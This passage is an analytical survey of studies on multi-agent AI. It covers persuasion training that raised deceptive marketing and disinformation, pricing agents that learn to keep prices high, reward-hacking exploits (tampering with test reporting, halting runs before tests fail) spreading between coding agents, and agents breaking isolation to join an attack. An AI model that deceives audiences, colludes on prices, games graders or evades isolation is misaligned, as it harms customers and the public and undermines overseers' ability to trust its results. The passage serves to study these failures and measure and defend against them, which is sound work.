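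Sometimes only one agent's reward needs to change. If restraining is always the better choice for one agent, the other will restrain too, because it then gets 3 rather than 2.9. This halves the total change in reward to 1.1. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to larger systems in *A Principle of Targeted Intervention for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They give one agent an additional goal and rely on its influence to guide the rest. They demonstrated the method in Hanabi, a cooperative card game. Their theory covers choosing among equilibria that are equally good at the main task, which is a narrower problem than getting a team out of a bad equilibrium.

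## How one agent's wrong reward affects the others

In the grabbing game, giving the mistaken bonus to just one agent makes both agents grab, even though the other agent's reward is correct. Competition can therefore spread the effects of a reward error between agents that never communicate. Agents that work together can also spread an error by imitation, because an agent that has learned to cheat its grader leaves behind code and plans that others can copy.

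### Training models to win over an audience

For a company training a model to sell things, an obvious reward is whether people buy. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested what else models learn from this kind of reward. They gave two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, three jobs: writing sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for congressional candidates, and social media posts about news articles. They instructed the models to stay faithful to the product description, biography or article.

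For each item, a model wrote two versions. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, then played 20 characters, each of whom chose the product to buy, the candidate to vote for or the post to like. The characters saw only the two texts, so they couldn't check them against the original.

El and Zou trained the models in two ways. Rejection fine-tuning trains the model to produce the version that most of the audience preferred, along with the reasoning that led to it, and discards the other version. This amounts to a reward of 1 for winning and 0 for losing. Text feedback does the same but also trains the model to predict what each character thought of the two versions.

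The trained models then competed against their untrained versions on 1,024 new items per task, and GPT-4o checked the texts for problems. For example, it counted a text as disinformation if the text contained figures that weren't in the source.

El and Zou report in their summary that a 6.3 percent increase in sales came with 14.0 percent more deceptive marketing. A 4.9 percent gain in votes came with 22.3 percent more disinformation and 12.5 percent more populist rhetoric. On social media, 7.5 percent more engagement came with 188.6 percent more disinformation and 16.3 percent more encouragement of harmful behaviour. The gains in sales, votes and engagement are percentage points above an even split, so a 6.3 percent increase in sales means the trained model won 56.3 percent of the choices.

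| Task, model and training | Choices won | Problem counted | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 56.3% | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Sales, Llama, text feedback | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 52.4% | Disinformation | 5.70% | 6.97% |
| Elections, Llama, text feedback | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% |
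| Social media, Qwen, text feedback | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama, text feedback | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% |

The sales and election figures in the summary combine results from different training runs. The run that gained 6.3 points in sales had only a 5.7 percent increase in misrepresentation, and the 14.0 percent increase comes from the run that gained 5.9 points. In the elections, the 4.9-point gain is from Llama, while the increases in disinformation and populism are from Qwen, which gained 2.4 points. Combining the results doesn't always exaggerate the harm, since Llama's disinformation rose more than Qwen's, by 26.2 percent.

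Some of the percentages are also based on very few texts. The 14.0 percent rise in misrepresentation is about three more misleading pitches in 1,024. When El and Zou ran the same check three times on the untrained model, the count varied by more than that, from 18 to 26. The increase in Qwen's social media disinformation, from about 17 posts to 49, is much more convincing. But Llama's count fell from about 80 to 57 while its posts became more popular.

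### How far the simulated audiences support the conclusion

The 20 characters are an unusual audience that includes Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and an embittered actor from the film *Galaxy Quest*. El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The trained models again won more often. On average, misrepresentation rose by 18 percent and populism by 19 percent, but disinformation in the elections didn't change and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell by about 6 percent. Whether training for popularity makes a model less honest seems to depend a good deal on its audience.

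They also asked 38 people to choose between product descriptions by the trained and untrained Llama. People chose the trained model's text in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2 percent, very close to the 55.9 percent in the simulation. This is good evidence that simulated shoppers can predict which sales copy people like. The result doesn't extend to voters or social media users, and the test didn't measure whether anyone liked the false claims.

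False claims can't have contributed much to the gain in sales. GPT-4o flagged only 2.6 percent of the trained Llama's pitches as misleading. Even if those pitches had won every vote instead of half, they would have added only 1.3 points of the model's 5.9-point gain. Unless GPT-4o missed most of the misleading pitches, the model became more persuasive mainly by honest means, and a company that penalised false claims would probably lose few sales.

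The phrase "Moloch's Bargain" refers to a race to the bottom, in which each competitor has to match the others' bad behaviour. The experiment supports only the start of such a race. If two rival shops both trained their models as El and Zou did, they would split the sales evenly again, but any extra misrepresentation would remain. A shop that went back to the untrained model would lose about six points, so each shop would have a reason to keep the trained one. El and Zou trained for only one round and never let two rivals keep adapting to each other, so how far the race would go is a guess.

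### Profit as a reward

A pricing agent rewarded for its firm's profit may have no error in its reward from the firm's point of view, but two such agents can still harm the public by keeping prices high. Restraint benefited all the players in the grabbing game, whereas when two sellers avoid undercutting each other, their customers pay more, and neither agent's reward includes this loss.

Suppose two shops each earn 5 a day at a high price. A shop that undercuts the other earns 8 that day, but if the other then lowers its price for good, each earns 2 a day afterwards. With γ = 0.9, keeping the high price returns 5/(1 − 0.9) = 50, while undercutting returns 8 + 0.9 × 20 = 26. With γ = 0, keeping the high price returns 5 and undercutting returns 8. High prices can therefore last if the agents value future profits enough and each would respond to a cut by the other.

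Some evidence of this comes from outside simulations. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) cites Assad and colleagues' study of German petrol stations. Margins rose by almost a third when nearby competitors both adopted pricing algorithms, but didn't change significantly when only one did.

Simulated agents had seemed to learn too slowly to explain this, because Q-learning needs about a million pricing periods to reach collusive prices. Frick used a newer algorithm that also learns about nearby prices from each price it tries. Pairs of these agents could reach high prices in about 50,000 periods, or about six years if prices change hourly. In 36 percent of Frick's tests, the rival's learned response made a one-period price cut unprofitable. The simulated market had two identical firms, steady demand and no new competitors, all of which make collusion easier.

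### Testing whether anyone enforces a high price

A high price alone doesn't prove that agents are colluding, since they may have learned badly. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) proves that Q-learning firms can get stuck at high prices once they stop experimenting, and gives a minimum probability that high prices emerge.

Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, tested for enforcement directly. They copied a running market, forced one agent in the copy to cut its price for one period, and compared its rival's next price in the two markets. If both agents charge 1.81 and one is forced down to 1.63, a rival that matches the cut will charge 1.63 in the copy and 1.81 in the original. Both markets use the same random numbers, so any other difference between them is mostly due to the cut.

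They used this test on a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, which they had trained to maximise its own profit against different rivals. After training, each agent played against a copy of itself. The price index below is 0 at the competitive equilibrium and 1 at the monopoly price. The results are from one run of each kind.

| Rival during training | Price index after training | Response to a 10% price cut |
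|---|---|---|
| A copy of itself | 0.06 | None |
| A rival that copies its last price | 1.17 | None |
| A rival that undercuts it | 1.16 | Matches the cut |

The agent's reward was its own profit in every row, yet customers paid a competitive price in one case and slightly more than a monopoly price in the others. The discount factor mattered just as much, since an agent trained against the undercutting rival with γ = 0 had a price index of only 0.05.

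The agents in the last two rows charge almost the same price and earn the same profit, but a regulator would have to deal with them differently. The agent trained against a copying rival has learned that cutting its own price is unprofitable, but it doesn't respond when another firm cuts. A single firm that undercut it would profit, which could bring the high price down. The agent trained against an undercutting rival responds to a cut by lowering its own price. This was only a weak deterrent, because a 10 percent cut was unprofitable in only four of nine runs.

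Other work suggests that collusion is far from automatic. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) paired seven standard learning algorithms in a market where the cheaper seller gets all the customers. After 10 million periods, prices in 25 of the 28 pairings were near the competitive level.

They also tested language models that received their goal in a prompt, without further training. These models kept prices high when they set a price every period and could see the full price history, including their rival's prices. They moved towards competitive prices when they worked from summaries of their own results and updated their strategy every 25 periods. Hiding the rival's prices and summarising the history had the largest effects, so a regulator who inspects only the model and its prompt could miss the main cause. Reading the model's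 reasoning isn't enough either. *Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) compared nine language models and found that the one whose stated reasoning best matched its decisions still charged more than the competitive price.

### Reward hacking that spreads between coding agents

In a market, one agent affects another by changing which actions are profitable. Coding agents that work together can also learn from each other. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) from Meta and Duke University examined whether an agent that had learned to cheat in training would pass the habit on to agents that hadn't.

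The experiment began with two cheating agents made from small open models, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B and Gemma-3-12B. The models first trained on about 47,000 invented documents that mentioned weaknesses in a common testing tool and described exploiting them as misaligned. After ordinary instruction training, they practised hard programming problems with reinforcement learning. Their reward depended mainly on a grader that let submitted files interfere with the tests. The Qwen agent mostly learned to tamper with how results were reported, and the Gemma agent mostly learned to stop the run before the tests could fail.

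Hu and colleagues audited the results with a stricter grader that the agents never trained on. It runs each solution in isolation and compares the answers directly. They counted a submission as a confirmed hack only if it contained a known exploit, passed the leaky grader and failed the strict one. An exploit alone could be unused code in a correct solution, and a strict grader can reject a solution for unrelated reasons. They checked 400 confirmed hacks by hand, and all were genuine. But the rule misses other kinds of cheating, such as writing the expected answers into the program, so the true rates may be higher.

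They then gave clean models up to ten solutions that a cheating agent had written for other problems, and asked them to solve a new one. They described the examples as teammates' solutions that had passed the grader. The clean models received no training, so anything they picked up came from the examples.

| Clean model | Hacks after 10 examples from the Qwen agent | Hacks after 10 examples from the Gemma agent |
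|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.9% | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.5% | 14.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 40.9% | 15.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17.4% | 12.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.0% | 0.2% |

The Qwen agent's trick spread more easily, probably because it looked like ordinary testing code that a team might reuse. A low rate of cheating is hard to interpret, because a model may have refused to cheat or been unable to make the trick work.

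A low rate on this test does not mean that a model is safe elsewhere. GPT-5.5 almost never hacked on its first attempt, but it hacked in about 25 percent of cases when that attempt failed and it could try again. Llama-3.3-70B never copied the Qwen agent's trick from code, but when the Qwen agent wrote plans for Llama and revised them after failures, Llama hacked on 41 percent of the problems, compared with none when a clean planner did the same job. In a third arrangement, the agents shared a memory of past submissions and their results, and 29 percent of Claude Opus 4.7's submissions were hacks.

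Both the invented documents and the reinforcement learning were necessary. Agents that had only one of the two passed on almost nothing.

### When hacks spread and when they die out

Hu and colleagues also built chains of six clean coders, all based on the same model. Only the first saw the cheating agent's work. Each later coder saw passing solutions from the one before it. Correct solutions usually replaced the hacks on the full set of problems, but on hard problems, which the model normally solved at most half the time, the hacks often persisted after the cheating agent was gone.

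In Gemini 3.1 Pro's chains, the Gemma agent's trick became more common as the chain went on. Comments justifying the trick also appeared in the code and became more frequent and persuasive. Qwen3-235B hacked 87 percent of the time when the ten examples came from the last coder in one of these chains, compared with 16 percent when they came from the original Gemma agent.

A short formula describes when a rare hack spreads. Let k be the number of examples each coder sees, θ₁ the probability that it hacks after seeing exactly one hacked example, and u₀ the probability that it passes the leaky grader when it has seen none. If a small share x of the passing solutions are hacks, the next coder's share will be about Rx, where:

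R = kθ₁/u₀

Hacks become more common if R is above 1 and rarer if it is below 1. Suppose k = 5, θ₁ = 0.1 and 2 percent of the solutions are hacks. Out of 1,000 attempts, about 100 will include a hacked example, and about 10 of those will produce a new hack. On hard problems with u₀ = 0.25, the coders will also produce about 250 ordinary passes, so the hacks' share rises to about 4 percent. On easy problems with u₀ = 0.8, they will produce about 800 ordinary passes, and the share falls to a little over 1 percent. The coders are equally willing to cheat in both cases, but on easy problems they produce more honest work for the next coder to copy.

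For Gemini 3.1 Pro on hard problems, Hu and colleagues estimated R at 3.40 (95 percent confidence interval 1.44 to 6.34) when the hacked example included a justification, and below 1 when it didn't. They then tested the formula by adding correct solutions to the pool. The formula predicted that hacks would stop growing when correct solutions made up about 53 percent of the added submissions. In the test, hacks grew when no correct solutions were added, persisted at 36 percent, and declined at 53 and 69 percent.

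The formula applies only while hacks are rare. It also assumes that coders respond the same way throughout the chain, which is doubtful because the comments become more persuasive. A team with R below 1 could still have a problem if it started with many hacks.

### Routing and code review

An agent can be affected by another's hacking without copying it. In one test, a clean model assigned each problem to one of four coders, using their past work and their record with the leaky grader. Several models gave more problems to the cheating coder, whose record the grader had inflated, than to a clean version of the same coder. If the team shared solutions, the others would also see more of the cheating coder's code.

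In another test, a clean model combined four coders' submissions into a final answer. When at least one clean coder had passed the leaky grader, the final answer was almost never a hack. When only the cheating coder had passed, Claude Opus 4.7 delivered a hack 43 percent of the time with the Gemma agent on the team and 23 percent with the Qwen agent, while many other models never did.

Hu and colleagues tried two kinds of code review in teams where the Qwen agent wrote the plans. Asking coders to check whether their own solution was genuine reduced hacking for every model, but most still hacked sometimes. A separate reviewer worked better. Several reviewers let through almost no hacks, but even those rejected some correct solutions. Telling the reviewers that a submission had passed its tests made most of them more likely to accept a hack.

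Rejecting correct work can help hacks spread, because it removes solutions that would have diluted them. A reviewer who accepts a share h of hacks and a share n of other passing solutions changes R to R × h/n. With R = 3.4, a reviewer who accepts 20 percent of hacks and 80 percent of other solutions lowers it to 0.85, so hacks die out. A stricter reviewer who accepts only 15 percent of hacks but also only 40 percent of other solutions leaves R at about 1.3, so hacks keep spreading.

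These results cover short Python problems and three known exploits, and the cheating agents came from training designed to produce them. Hacks could spread only because a leaky grader selected the solutions shown to the next coder. Using the strict grader instead would have stopped every confirmed hack at the first step, so fixing the grader is better than relying on review.

### Measuring the whole system

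A designer of a system with several agents should measure what happens to people whose interests aren't part of any agent's reward. For pricing agents, that means comparing the price customers pay with the competitive price. For sales agents, it means counting false claims per thousand messages before and after training. The designer should report the counts along with the percentage change, since a 14 percent rise can mean only three more messages per thousand.

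The designer should also change one agent's behaviour and see how the others respond, as Tran and Yu did by forcing a price cut. In a coding team, the designer can put a known hack among the shared examples and count how many new hacks follow. The test has to include the conditions the agents will face, such as hard problems, second attempts and being able to see rivals' prices, because each one changed the results.

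A strict check on the finished product shows whether a hack reached the user. Running the same check on the code, plans and memory that agents pass to each other shows where the hack came from and whether it is spreading. If one agent starts getting much more of the work, the designer should run the strict check on its submissions to see whether the agent is better or has found a weakness in the grader.

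Agents may also share information through channels nobody intended. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents communicated on a message board during the July 2026 evaluation that led to the Hugging Face break-in, although they should have been isolated. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the evaluation scored them.

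A few trials without a hack are weak evidence that hacks won't spread. Suppose coders see five examples each and normally pass half the time. Then R, the average number of new hacks each hack leads to, stays below 1 only if θ₁, the chance that a coder hacks after seeing one hacked example, is below 10 percent. If 30 attempts with one hacked example produce no hacks, the upper limit on θ₁ at 95 percent confidence is still almost 10 percent, so R could be close to 1. After 300 such attempts without a hack, the upper limits fall to about 1 percent for θ₁ and 0.1 for R.
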